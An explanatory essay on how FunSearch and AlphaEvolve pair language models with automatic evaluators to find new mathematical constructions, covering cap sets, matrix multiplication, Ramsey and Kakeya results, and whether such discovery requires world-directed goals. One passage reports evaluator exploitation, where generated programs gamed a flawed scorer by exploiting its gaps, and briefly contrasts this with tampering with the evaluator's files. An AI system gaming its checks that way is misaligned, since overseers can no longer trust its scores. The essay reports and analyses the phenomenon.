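# Where new mathematics comes from when language models search against automatic scorers, and whether it takes goals about the world

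## How a language model and an automatic scorer search together

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) are Google DeepMind systems that search for new mathematical constructions and algorithms. Each pairs a large language model, the *generator*, which writes programs, with ordinary code, the *evaluator*, which runs and scores them. The quantity the evaluator measures, such as the size of a set, is the *scoring objective*. The system stores programs with better scores in a database and includes some of them in the generator's next prompt. This cycle is the *scoring loop*, and a single project may repeat it thousands or millions of times.

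Both systems have found objects and procedures that nobody had written down before, including a larger set of points than mathematicians had found in a much-studied problem. The generator in FunSearch was an *imitation-trained model*, meaning that its developers had trained it to predict text and code that people wrote. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it without further training on the problems they wanted to solve. Such a model might be expected to return what people already know, so its role in finding something new raises the question of which part of the system was responsible for the discovery.

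### The cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which are collections of points with no three on a line. Each point has n coordinates, all of them 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic is modulo 3, so counting goes 0, 1, 2 and then returns to 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their entries add up to 0 modulo 3 in every coordinate. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

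In two dimensions, the nine points form a three-by-three grid. The points (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) form a line. So do (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), because a line that leaves the grid at the top comes back in at the bottom. There are four ways to pick three of the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and the sums are (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). None of these is (0,0), so the four points are a cap set.

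Adding any fifth point puts three points on a line. For example, (2,2) lies on a line with (0,0) and (1,1). No other choice of five points forms a cap set either. Each row of the grid can hold at most two points of a cap set, so five points would leave one row with a single point, P. Four lines pass through P, and together they cover the grid. One of them is P's row, which contains none of the other four points. Those four must therefore lie on the other three lines, so at least two of them share a line with P.

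Arguments of this kind work only in low dimensions, and mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of candidate sets at around 3^1600, too many to try them all. Checking a proposed set is easy. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can go through the pairs and look for that third point in the set. A set of 512 points has only 130,816 pairs. FunSearch depends on problems like this one, which are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check.

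### FunSearch step by step

A run begins with a Python file that people write. The file contains an evaluator, which returns the size of a set if it is a valid cap set and nothing otherwise. It also contains a *skeleton*, the part of the program that stays fixed except for one function that the generator may rewrite.

For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking option at each step and never undoes a choice. It computes a numerical priority for every point and sorts the points from highest to lowest. Then it works down the list, adding each point to the set unless it would complete a line with two points already there. The generator writes only the priority function, which takes a point and returns its priority. The starting version returns 0 for every point.

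In two dimensions the priority function makes no difference, because any three points not on a common line rule out only three of the other six, so the greedy procedure always reaches four. In high dimensions the order matters a great deal, since an early bad choice blocks many later good ones. The skeleton can in principle produce the best answer, because a function that returned 1 for every point of the largest cap set and 0 for every other point would make the greedy procedure build exactly that set. It is hard to write such a function in a few lines without already knowing the set. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical study of this and other computer-assisted results, points out that Romera-Paredes and colleagues leave open whether FunSearch can survey the whole space of priority programs.

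Each turn of the loop starts with a prompt containing two earlier priority functions, which the system draws from its database and labels by score, the weaker as version 0 and the stronger as version 1. Below them it adds the header of a version 2, with a comment describing it as an improvement on version 1, and the generator writes the body. The prompt contains hardly anything else about the problem beyond a one-line description stating that the code finds large cap sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose two examples because two worked better than one, with diminishing returns beyond that. They attribute the benefit of multiple examples to the model picking up patterns across the programs.

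The generator was Codey, a code-writing model that Google built on its PaLM 2 family. The researchers chose a fast model over a better but slower one because the method needs many samples, on the order of a million for each of their results. About 15 copies of the generator ran at the same time and sent their output to about 150 evaluators on ordinary processors.

The evaluator inserts the new function into the skeleton, runs the whole program for several values of n, and combines the resulting set sizes into one score, for example their mean. It discards programs that crash, run out of time or memory, or return an invalid set. Language models often produce plausible code that is wrong, and this step keeps their errors from accumulating. A useless program can still pass, but it gets a low score and rarely appears in a later prompt.

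The remaining programs go into the database, where the system favours candidates with higher scores, a process called *selection*. A search that keeps only the best program and repeatedly alters it tends to get stuck at a local optimum, a program that no small change improves although much better programs exist elsewhere. FunSearch therefore divides its programs among separate populations, or islands, and builds each prompt from programs on one island only. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, there were ten islands, and every four hours the system emptied the five whose best programs had the lowest scores. It then restarted each of them from the top program of a randomly chosen surviving island.

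Within an island, the system groups together programs that earn identical scores on all test inputs. It then draws a group at random, with a preference for high scores. If s_i is the score of group i, the probability of drawing it is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T), with T = T₀ · (1 − (c mod N) / N),

where c is the number of programs on the island so far. The quantity T, the temperature, sets how strong the preference is. With the published values, T₀ = 0.1 and N = 30,000, a group that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to come up at the start of a cycle and about 7.4 times as likely halfway through. As T approaches zero the best group crowds out the rest, and after 30,000 programs T jumps back to 0.1 and weaker groups get another chance. Once the system has a group, it picks a program from it with a preference for shorter ones.

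The procedure does not change the generator's parameters. Whatever a run has accumulated is in the database, and it reaches the generator only through the two functions in the prompt. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* stresses that the loop had to run millions of times, through a long succession of intermediate programs, to produce the record-setting function.

The same system works on other problems once people replace the evaluator and the skeleton. In online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible, the language model revises a function that gives a priority to each bin instead of each point. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published a version for working mathematicians in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025). Users only have to edit a small segment of Python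 and pick a language model from one of several providers.

### Why the loop searches over programs

A more obvious design would have the loop alter the set of points directly, by adding or removing points. Many computer searches in mathematics work this way. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, discusses the choice using an example from graph theory. The goal is to find a network on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles and no cycles of length four. The standard approach starts from a random network and makes small changes for as long as the score goes up. Each change takes almost no computation, whereas a call to a language model is slow and takes far more, so a search over programs will examine thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates and has to make better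 use of each one.

A search among short programs may work better than a direct search because many of the best mathematical objects are regular, and regular objects have short descriptions. The Hoffman–Singleton graph, the optimal network in the example, is one of these. The many mediocre networks where a direct search gets stuck may have no short description, and if so, a search among short programs will seldom encounter them. Georgiev and colleagues add that many natural programs can generate the same optimal object, which gives the search more than one way to find it.

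Romera-Paredes and colleagues make a related point using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. FunSearch favours objects for which this length is small, because its database favours short programs and language models tend to write compact, human-looking code. For example, a program only a few lines long generates one of their results, a collection of more than 200,000 vectors that serves as a kind of recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. They believe that favouring short programs helps FunSearch succeed at this scale, which fits their results but depends on the problem. If the best object has no pattern, this preference leads the search away from it.

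Programs also have the practical advantage that people can read them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on FunSearch, as calling FunSearch's solutions "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers." A function that builds a list of 512 points may reveal symmetries that a mathematician would struggle to see in the list itself.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the method works best when the evaluator is fast, the score reflects partial progress, and people can isolate the part of the program that needs a new idea. They give theorem proving as an example of a problem outside its scope, because it is unclear how to score a failed proof by how close it came to succeeding.

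### AlphaEvolve and the search for search routines

AlphaEvolve keeps the loop and relaxes most of the restrictions on it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems roughly as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the generator may change | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
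| Evaluation of one program | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines in parallel |
| Samples from the generator | millions | thousands can be enough |
| Generator | small models, no gain from larger ones | the strongest models available, with a gain |
| Content of the prompt | earlier programs only | earlier programs, scores, outputs, instructions, literature |
| Scoring objective | one | one or several |

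In AlphaEvolve, the user marks the blocks of code that the generator may change, and the rest of the code is the skeleton. The generator usually returns a list of edits instead of a whole new program, each with a passage to remove and the text to replace it. Novikov and colleagues used two Google models together. Gemini 2.0 Flash made many quick suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro made fewer but better ones.

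AlphaEvolve's prompts can give the generator more information than FunSearch's. A FunSearch prompt shows which of two functions did better, but not why. An AlphaEvolve prompt can include the scores and output of earlier programs, an explanation of the problem, relevant equations and even research papers as PDF files. The generator can also write instructions for later prompts, which the system stores in a separate database and refines alongside the programs. These additions presumably help explain why AlphaEvolve can use thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, but the models also improved over the same period, so comparing the two systems does not separate the two causes.

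Evaluation is also more elaborate. New programs face easy tests first, and only those that do well go on to more demanding ones. The user can specify several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when only one score matters, perhaps because programs that do well on different scores have different structures and so give the generator more varied material. The user can also have a separate language model grade qualities that are hard to capture in code, such as simplicity, in which case the evaluator is no longer purely mechanical.

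The change with the largest consequences for mathematics is what Georgiev and colleagues call *search mode*. In FunSearch, the language model revises a program that builds the object, whereas in search mode it revises a program that searches for one. This program receives the best construction so far and a fixed amount of time to find a better one, and its score is that of the best object it finds. Georgiev and colleagues mention 100 seconds as a typical limit, and Novikov and colleagues mention 1,000. Search mode largely makes up for the slowness of the language model, because one call now produces a routine that can test millions of candidates without calling the model again.

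Search mode also lets the method change during a run. Early on, the routines that score well make large gains from a poor starting point. Later, when the starting point is already good, routines that make small, problem-specific refinements score better. The final object is often the product of a chain of different routines, each starting from the previous one's result. The object can still be studied, but the process that led to it may be hard to interpret, and the last routine may be of no use without its predecessors. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build the object directly suit problems with highly symmetric solutions, and that search routines suit other problems.

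In *generalizer mode*, the program must instead produce a good construction for any n, and its score depends on how well it does over a range of values of n. If AlphaEvolve's solutions for small n follow a pattern, the generator may be able to write that pattern as a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues describe this mode as harder than search mode, but also as the source of some of their most exciting results. They found that giving the system less information, by including only the solutions for small n in the prompt, often helped.

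In both modes, people still have to supply a lot. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to start with working code and the measures they want to improve it by, and warns that the system will not turn a plain-language description into a program. Even so, AlphaEvolve has spread well beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) mentions uses in physics and electricity grids, and in July 2026 Beyer's *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* announced that all Google Cloud customers could use it.

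### Three places the novelty could come from

The procedure leaves three candidates for the source of what is new in the results.

The language model is the obvious candidate for the source of the new mathematics. In FunSearch it writes every line of the priority function after the first trivial version, and it was trained on an enormous amount of human code, from which it may have learned which changes to a program are worth trying. On this account, the new construction combines ideas that the model already contained. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who developed FunSearch, believe that the model makes little use of the problem's context and mainly supplies varied, working programs, a few of which are interesting.

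Another possibility is selection. Each suggestion may be a modest variation on what was in the prompt, and the difference between the first program and the last may come from the system keeping the better suggestions thousands of times. Biologists explain the eye in a similar way, without assuming that any single mutation contained the design.

On the third account, the credit belongs to the scoring objective and the people who wrote it. They chose the problem, worked out how to score candidate solutions with a number, and wrote a skeleton that left open only the part that needed a new idea. These decisions fix the *search space*, the set of all candidates the loop can reach, and determine which candidates count as better.

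The accounts are compatible, and search mode makes the credit even harder to divide. In this mode, the generator writes a routine rather than the mathematical object itself, and the routine finds the object through numerical work that neither the generator nor the people could have done by hand. Researchers try to separate the contributions with *removal experiments* (usually called ablations), in which they remove or replace one part of a system and compare the results.

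### What would count as a goal about the world

These systems have a goal in one sense, since the whole loop pushes towards higher scores, such as those for larger cap sets. The question that matters for AI safety is whether a system has a *world-directed goal*, a goal about states of the world outside the formal task. Three tests help to determine whether it does.

The size of a cap set is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on what happens in the world, but some AlphaEvolve scores do. When Novikov and colleagues used the system to improve how Google's data centres assign jobs to machines, a simulator computed the score from records of past workloads. When they used it to speed up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, the score was the code's running time on real chips, which is a physical quantity, although a narrow one.

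*Does the system model the effects of its outputs on the world?* A system passes this test if it predicts what its outputs will cause outside the task and uses those predictions to choose among them. Knowing many facts about the world, as a language model does from its training text, is not enough. A chess program predicts the consequences of its moves very well, but only on the board. To pass, it would have to choose moves for an effect outside the game, such as making its opponent more willing to play again.

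*Does the system choose means outside its allotted channel?* In FunSearch the channel is the body of one function, which runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. A program can raise its score through a fault in the evaluator without doing what the evaluator was meant to reward, which is called *evaluator exploitation*. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this repeatedly. In one kind of case, the evaluator was supposed to check that a function was positive everywhere but checked it only at separate points, and programs could exploit the gaps. A program that does this is still only submitted for scoring, so it stays inside its channel. Going outside would take an action such as editing the evaluator's files or contacting another computer for an answer.

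A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. A thermostat passes only one: its target refers to the world, because it responds to a real temperature, but it models nothing and can act only through its switch. A system that passes all three has a world-directed goal in the full sense. It is also a *goal-directed agent*, one that chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome. Passing only one test is much weaker evidence of such a goal.

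The distinction is central to a dispute in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The dispute is about whether a system must have goals about the world to discover new things. Some hold that a system with a formal score and a narrow channel can extend human knowledge without such goals. If they are right, people could have at least part of the scientific benefit of advanced AI without building agents that might resist correction or gather resources for their own ends. Others reply that problems with a ready-made evaluator are a small and unusual part of science. In the rest of science, they argue, a discoverer has to decide which questions are worth asking, plan experiments and obtain the means to carry them out, and a system that can do all this will have goals about the world.

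## What these systems found and in what sense it was new

Whether discovery requires goals about the world depends partly on what counts as new. A result can be a *record*, such as a larger set or a more efficient algorithm than any published before. It can be *absent from the training data*, so the language model cannot have copied it. It can also contain a *new idea*, a method or structure that mathematicians did not have before and can use on other problems.

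A result can have one of these properties without the others. A random network on 50 vertices has almost certainly never appeared in any text, but it sets no record and nobody learns anything from it. A long search by familiar methods can beat a record by a single point without any new idea. A record usually shows that the object was absent from the training data, since a model cannot copy what nobody has written down. That inference fails if someone had already published an equally good result and the people announcing the record overlooked it.

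### Cap sets and admissible sets

Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points. FunSearch found one with 512, though only in a small minority of its runs. Mathematicians had built the older set by combining cap sets from lower dimensions. The simplest way to combine two sets is to pair every point of one with every point of the other, which gives 112 × 4 = 448 points for the best sets in six and two dimensions. More intricate combinations had reached 496. FunSearch's skeleton and prompt contained nothing about combining sets.

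The 512-point set is a record, so the generator cannot have copied it from a published source. It is harder to judge whether the set contains a new idea, because it resembles a known construction. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the winning function by hand until they could describe the set directly, and they noticed similarities to the Hill cap, the decades-old construction behind the best set in six dimensions.

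A record in one dimension also reveals little about how cap sets grow as the dimension rises. Mathematicians measure that growth by the capacity,

C = sup_n c(n)^(1/n),

where c(n) is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. The capacity is roughly the factor by which the largest set grows with each extra dimension. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2016 that it is below 2.756. Any single cap set gives a lower bound. The 112 points in six dimensions give 112^(1/6), or about 2.196, while the new 512 points in eight dimensions give only about 2.181. The record in eight dimensions thus did nothing for the capacity, and the researchers needed a different target.

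They chose *admissible sets*, which mathematicians had already used for this purpose. An admissible set is a collection of vectors of length n with entries 0, 1 and 2 that meets three conditions:

- every vector has the same number w of non-zero entries;
- no two vectors have their non-zero entries in exactly the same places;
- for any three vectors, there is a place where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order.

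Each entry stands for one of three small cap sets, and each vector stands for all the points formed by joining one point from each entry's set, in order. For example, the vectors (0,1) and (1,0) form an admissible set with n = 2 and w = 1. If 0 stands for the one-dimensional set {2} and 1 for {0, 1}, then (0,1) gives the points (2,0) and (2,1), and (1,0) gives (0,2) and (1,2). These four points form a cap set of the largest size possible in two dimensions.

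The conditions prevent lines. Mathematicians pick the small sets so that three points never add up to zero if two come from set 0 and one from either of the other sets, or if all three come from different sets. If three points come from three different vectors, the last condition guarantees that one of these combinations occurs in some place. If two points come from one vector and the third from another, the first vector has a 0 in some place where the other does not, so the first combination occurs there and again rules out a line. Three different points from a single vector cannot form a line because the small sets are cap sets.

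No two vectors in an admissible set have the same set of non-zero places, so the set contains at most one vector for each way of choosing w places out of n. Before FunSearch, the best bound on the capacity was 2.2180, which came from a complete set of 330 vectors with n = 11 and w = 7. FunSearch found a complete set of 792 vectors with n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the bound to 2.2184. After the researchers restricted the search to symmetric sets, FunSearch found one that gave 2.2194. It then found an incomplete set with n = 24 and w = 17, containing 237,984 of the 346,104 possible vectors, which gave 2.2202. In 2025 X-evolve, a system from another research group that also pairs a language model with a scorer, reached 2.2203.

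The step from 2.2180 to 2.2202 was about three times as large as the progress of the preceding two decades, though the gap to 2.756 remains wide. The bound is a record, and the vectors were new. The idea of using admissible sets to turn small cap sets into large ones came from earlier mathematicians, and FunSearch found a better admissible set.

### Multiplying four-by-four matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is an algorithm for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications of individual entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found an algorithm that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues presented it as the first improvement in 56 years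 on Strassen's method in this setting.

Taken by itself, the number 48 is not remarkable. Shmuel Winograd had a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and in 1970 Abraham Waksman brought it down to 46. Winograd's method rests on the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ involves only the first matrix and b₁b₂ only the second, so the algorithm can compute each once and use it four times. Each of the 16 entries of the answer then needs two new multiplications, which makes 32. The reusable products add 8 for each matrix, for a total of 48.

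The identity holds only if the entries commute, meaning that their order in a product does not matter. Multiplying out the brackets gives b₂a₂, but the correct answer contains a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers. But people mainly want small multiplication schemes so that they can build large ones from them. To multiply two matrices with 1,024 rows, one splits each into a 4×4 grid of blocks, applies the small scheme with the blocks as entries, and computes each product of blocks the same way, through five levels. The blocks are themselves matrices, for which AB and BA generally differ, so the methods of Winograd and Waksman give wrong answers when applied to blocks.

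Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's schemes never swap the order of the factors, so they can be used at every level. The example takes about 282 million multiplications of single numbers with Strassen's 49 per level, and about 255 million with AlphaEvolve's 48. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because the number of multiplications for n × n matrices rises as n^2.807 with Strassen's method and as n^2.792 with AlphaEvolve's. In 2022, an earlier DeepMind system found a scheme with 47 multiplications that also keeps the order, but that scheme works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

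The more serious challenge to the record is a paper that Igor Kaporin published in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve was announced. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) describes his scheme as a complex-valued algorithm for 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Kaporin found it with nonlinear least squares, a standard method of numerical fitting. AlphaEvolve therefore equalled the best published count for complex matrices but did not beat it.

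AlphaEvolve did find a different algorithm from Kaporin's. A change of basis multiplies the matrices by fixed invertible matrices and undoes the effect at the end. Applying different changes of basis to any such scheme produces a family of schemes with the same number of multiplications. Moran and colleagues prove that every scheme in the family of Kaporin's uses complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, had found a change of basis that converts AlphaEvolve's scheme into one that uses only fractions. The two schemes therefore belong to different families, so the generator cannot simply have reproduced Kaporin's.

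The case for a new idea is weaker, because Kaporin's success suggests that conventional numerical search could already reach 48. The scheme does have a structure that people could study. Dumas and colleagues report that its 48 products fall into two groups, of 16 and 32, and that its symmetries carry any product to any other in the same group, so one product from each group is enough to generate the whole algorithm. The researchers used this structure to find their conversion, but they add that mathematicians know little about where such symmetries come from.

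The conversion matters in practice because multiplying two complex numbers takes three or four real multiplications, which would cancel the saving for real matrices. Besides the 48 multiplications, Dumas and colleagues needed 315 additions and other fast operations. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* reduced that number to 204 in September 2026. With this improvement, multiplying large n × n matrices takes about 7.4 · n^2.792 operations. A standard variant of Strassen's method takes about 6 · n^2.807, so the new scheme needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows.

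### Results across many problems

Overall tallies are more informative than famous examples, which are a biased sample. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best published result on about 75 per cent of them, improved on it in about 20 per cent, and fell short on the remaining 5 per cent or so. Georgiev and colleagues, whose team included the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best published solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. The team reports every problem it tried, including some on which it spent little time.

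One of the shortfalls involved Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set contains, for every point in a finite space, all the other points on some line through that point. In two dimensions, mathematicians know of small Nikodym sets whenever the number of points on a line is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found only noticeably larger ones until the researchers told it what size was possible.

These tallies need some care because Georgiev and colleagues chose problems that can be stated as a search for an object with a high score. Such a search can show that an object exists but not that nothing better does, so for many of the problems AlphaEvolve could work on only one of the two bounds. They also think that experts using more traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. They stress the reduction in labour, since setting up a problem usually took them a few hours at most, which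 made it practical to go through dozens.

Matching a published result is also weaker evidence of discovery than it seems, because the generator may have been trained on the answer. A study of Ramsey numbers contains a clear example. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every network on n vertices contains either r vertices that are all joined or s vertices with no edges among them. A ring of five vertices contains neither three that are all joined nor three that are all unjoined, so R(3,3) is at least 6. For any r and s, a single network that contains neither group proves that R(r, s) is greater than the network's number of vertices.

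*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, March 2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had raised nine of these lower bounds. Five rose by one, for example R(3,13) from 60 to 61. The other four rose by three to six, and the largest gain was for R(4,19), from 213 to 219. AlphaEvolve also matched the exact value wherever it is known. For R(3,3) and R(3,4), however, it did no searching, because the language model had memorised suitable networks and wrote them straight into the program. Nagda and colleagues left these two cases out of their list of search algorithms.

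The finished networks behind the nine improved bounds cannot have come from memory, but the methods used to find them are mostly familiar. For R(3,13), the program starts from a network with the symmetry of a ring and adds vertices one at a time. It joins each new vertex to at least one member of every group of 12 vertices with no links between them, so that no such group can grow to 13. It then improves the network by simulated annealing, a standard technique that accepts some changes for the worse to escape local optima. For R(4,13), it starts from the same kind of algebraic network that the previous record-holders used in 2015, but improves it in a different way.

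R(4,10) is an exception. AlphaEvolve only equalled the record there, but Nagda and colleagues believe that its search strategy is absent from the literature. If they are right, the method was new even though the result wasn't. A new idea in the fuller sense should also be useful elsewhere, but the study's search programs did poorly when the researchers tried them on other Ramsey numbers. The set-up that people wrote does carry over, since the same one produced all of these programs. Earlier researchers had typically designed a separate search for each handful of records. AlphaEvolve is no longer the only automated route, since a general-purpose coding agent, guided by one author, wrote the code behind the bounds in *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026).

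People and AlphaEvolve contributed more equally to an August 2026 result on the matrix multiplication exponent, ω. This is the smallest number for which roughly n^ω operations are enough to multiply two n×n matrices when n is very large. The schoolbook method gives 3, and no method can go below 2 because the answer has n² entries. The best upper bounds on ω are far lower than any from the 4×4 schemes and come from a theoretical technique called the laser method, whose algorithms are worth using only for matrices of astronomical size. The current form of the method requires solving a hard numerical optimisation problem, and every valid solution proves an upper bound on ω.

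Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They first reformulated the problem to run on parallel hardware, which let them work with about 7 million adjustable numbers, up from about 25,000 in earlier work. They then wrote a new optimiser using techniques from machine learning, which lowered the bound by about 0.000097. After that, they let AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimiser, using a score that depended on the bound after a run of about five hours. This brought the total reduction to about 0.000162.

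AlphaEvolve thus contributed about 40 per cent of the improvement, by making the final refinement to a program that people had already made good enough to set a record. The solution, a list of millions of numbers, was new. The mathematical theory came entirely from people, and Dupont and colleagues expect that any much larger improvement will need new mathematical ideas. Still, their gain is similar in size to most that mathematicians have made in the past 40 years.

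### The Kakeya construction in four dimensions

In one case, Georgiev and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve's construction of a Kakeya set with a published one in detail. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction. The space is the same kind as in the cap set problem, but with arithmetic modulo a prime p instead of 3, so every line has p points. The whole space qualifies, and the task is to find a set that is as small as possible.

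The researchers ran AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode and scored each program by the average size of its sets for many large primes, relative to the space. In four dimensions it found a construction for all primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. The size of the set is at most

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16,

plus an error that grows no faster than p^(3/2). The best published construction has the same first two terms and leaves the coefficient of p² open. For p = 101, the first two terms come to about 13.6 million points and the third to about 7,000. Any improvement on the published set is confined to terms of that smaller order, and Georgiev and colleagues say only that there may be a modest one.

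They then compared the new sets with the published ones. After trivial changes of variable, the two constructions coincide exactly outside a three-dimensional subspace, which contains only one in every p points of the space, and they are fairly similar inside it. Both rely on polynomial conditions involving quadratic residues, the numbers that are squares modulo p. The new construction is a marginal record, and its main idea was already in print.

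Georgiev and colleagues consider this result a great example of AlphaEvolve finding structures with deep number-theoretic properties, especially because they had not given it the earlier paper. But the paper was public, and the language model may have seen it in training. The close match could therefore mean that the search loop found the structure independently, or that the model partly remembered it. A rerun with a model whose training data ended before the paper appeared would help distinguish these explanations.

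In three and five dimensions, AlphaEvolve again matched the two leading terms of the published construction and refined the smaller ones, which the earlier mathematicians had not tried to optimise. Deep Think, a separate Google reasoning system, wrote the proof for four dimensions, and the researchers checked it by hand. This proof contains the most surprising mathematics. It connects the construction to elliptic curves, a class of cubic equations central to number theory, and this connection explains the unusual p^(3/2) in the error.

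AlphaEvolve's work on Nikodym sets in three dimensions led indirectly to a new idea. It produced a promising construction built from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse with Deep Think. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and added their own probabilistic arguments. Their construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best published one, and it became the basis of a separate paper by Tao.

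### Constructions within reach of current mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had discovered because of the work needed to find the right combination of standard ideas for a particular problem. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new insight.

The people who made this judgement ran the system on dozens of problems and had every reason to present it favourably, so their modesty makes the judgement more credible. It also fits the matrix and Ramsey results, where the programs mostly combined established techniques in new ways. But people can usually tell what was within reach only afterwards. Before 2023, nobody could have known that a short priority function in a greedy algorithm would beat the 496-point cap set. There is also no sharp line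 between a new combination of standard ideas and a new idea, since much of human mathematics consists of such combinations.

A proposal by Georgiev and colleagues would make the judgement easier to test. They suggest running tools like AlphaEvolve systematically on large classes of open problems and labelling those the tools fail to solve as "AlphaEvolve-hard". If they are right about the system's limits, mathematicians who later solve these problems should find that most of them needed an insight that was not in the literature. If many needed only more computing time or a better language model, the limit lay in the tool rather than in the kind of mathematics.

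## The case that the language model supplied the novelty

If AlphaEvolve mostly finds new combinations of standard ideas, as Georgiev and colleagues conclude, the language model may be the source of its results. The evaluator can measure a cap set but contains no method for enlarging it, and the database holds only the starting program and the programs the model has written since. The model can draw on techniques from the enormous amount of human code in its training data. On this account, training steers the model toward plausible programs, and the search would be hopeless without that guidance.

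Suppose, to use invented figures, that an improvement requires ten new symbols in a program, and each could be any of 50. That leaves 50^10 possibilities, about 100 million billion, and a run of a million samples would almost certainly miss the right one. If the model's knowledge of code in effect narrows each symbol to two plausible options, only 1,024 possibilities remain. A modest preference at each symbol therefore makes a short passage much easier to find. But a whole function of 100 symbols, with two options each, would still leave about 10^30 programs, so even on this account the model needs a loop that lets it build the function in stages.

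Google DeepMind's publicity leaned towards this view. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced FunSearch by saying that language models "excel at combining concepts", and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's FunSearch cracks mathematical puzzles with a LLM* quotes Romera-Paredes calling the model "a creativity engine". The research paper takes the more cautious view that the model mainly supplies variety.

### Whether imitation caps ability

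An obvious objection to this view is that a model trained to reproduce human work should not be able to go beyond it. Connor Blake argues on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, that people make mistakes and understand most situations incompletely. Given such training data, he writes, "it seems highly implausible to me that enough information can be extracted" for valid predictions about very complex or abstract topics. A biologist commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an essay on the same question, applies a similar idea to code. He expects that the further an algorithm departs from what was probably in the model's training data, the less likely the model is to write it correctly.

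One reply is that a model can exceed each of its sources by combining them. It learns from the code of many programmers and can join techniques from people who never read each other's work. The winning FunSearch programs look like examples of this. In the function behind the 512-point cap set, the priority of a point depends on whether the same entry appears at matching distances from the two ends of its list of coordinates. Python has a standard notation for counting from the end of a list, so such comparisons are easy for a model trained on Python to write. The function behind the complete admissible set of length 12 groups positions by their remainder on division by four (0, 4 and 8 together, then 1, 5 and 9, and so on), which programmers do all the time. The new step was to use these familiar devices to rank points and vectors in these problems.

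Research on automated algorithm design also suggests that known techniques are important raw material. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that example programs and the instructions attached to them were the parts of the prompt that most influenced the code language models wrote. They then gave the models established optimisation algorithms as examples and used a very simple search, which keeps one program and replaces it only when a new one does at least as well. They tested three language models on two collections of problems, 47 in all, without telling the models what the problems were. In five of the six pairings of model and collection, the simple search had the best average rank among seven methods, some much more elaborate.

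This result supports the idea that good new programs are often variations on good old ones. It helps less in determining whether the old programs have to come from the model's training, because here people put them in the prompt. The tracing method divides influence among the parts of the prompt, so it cannot measure how much the model's parameters contributed.

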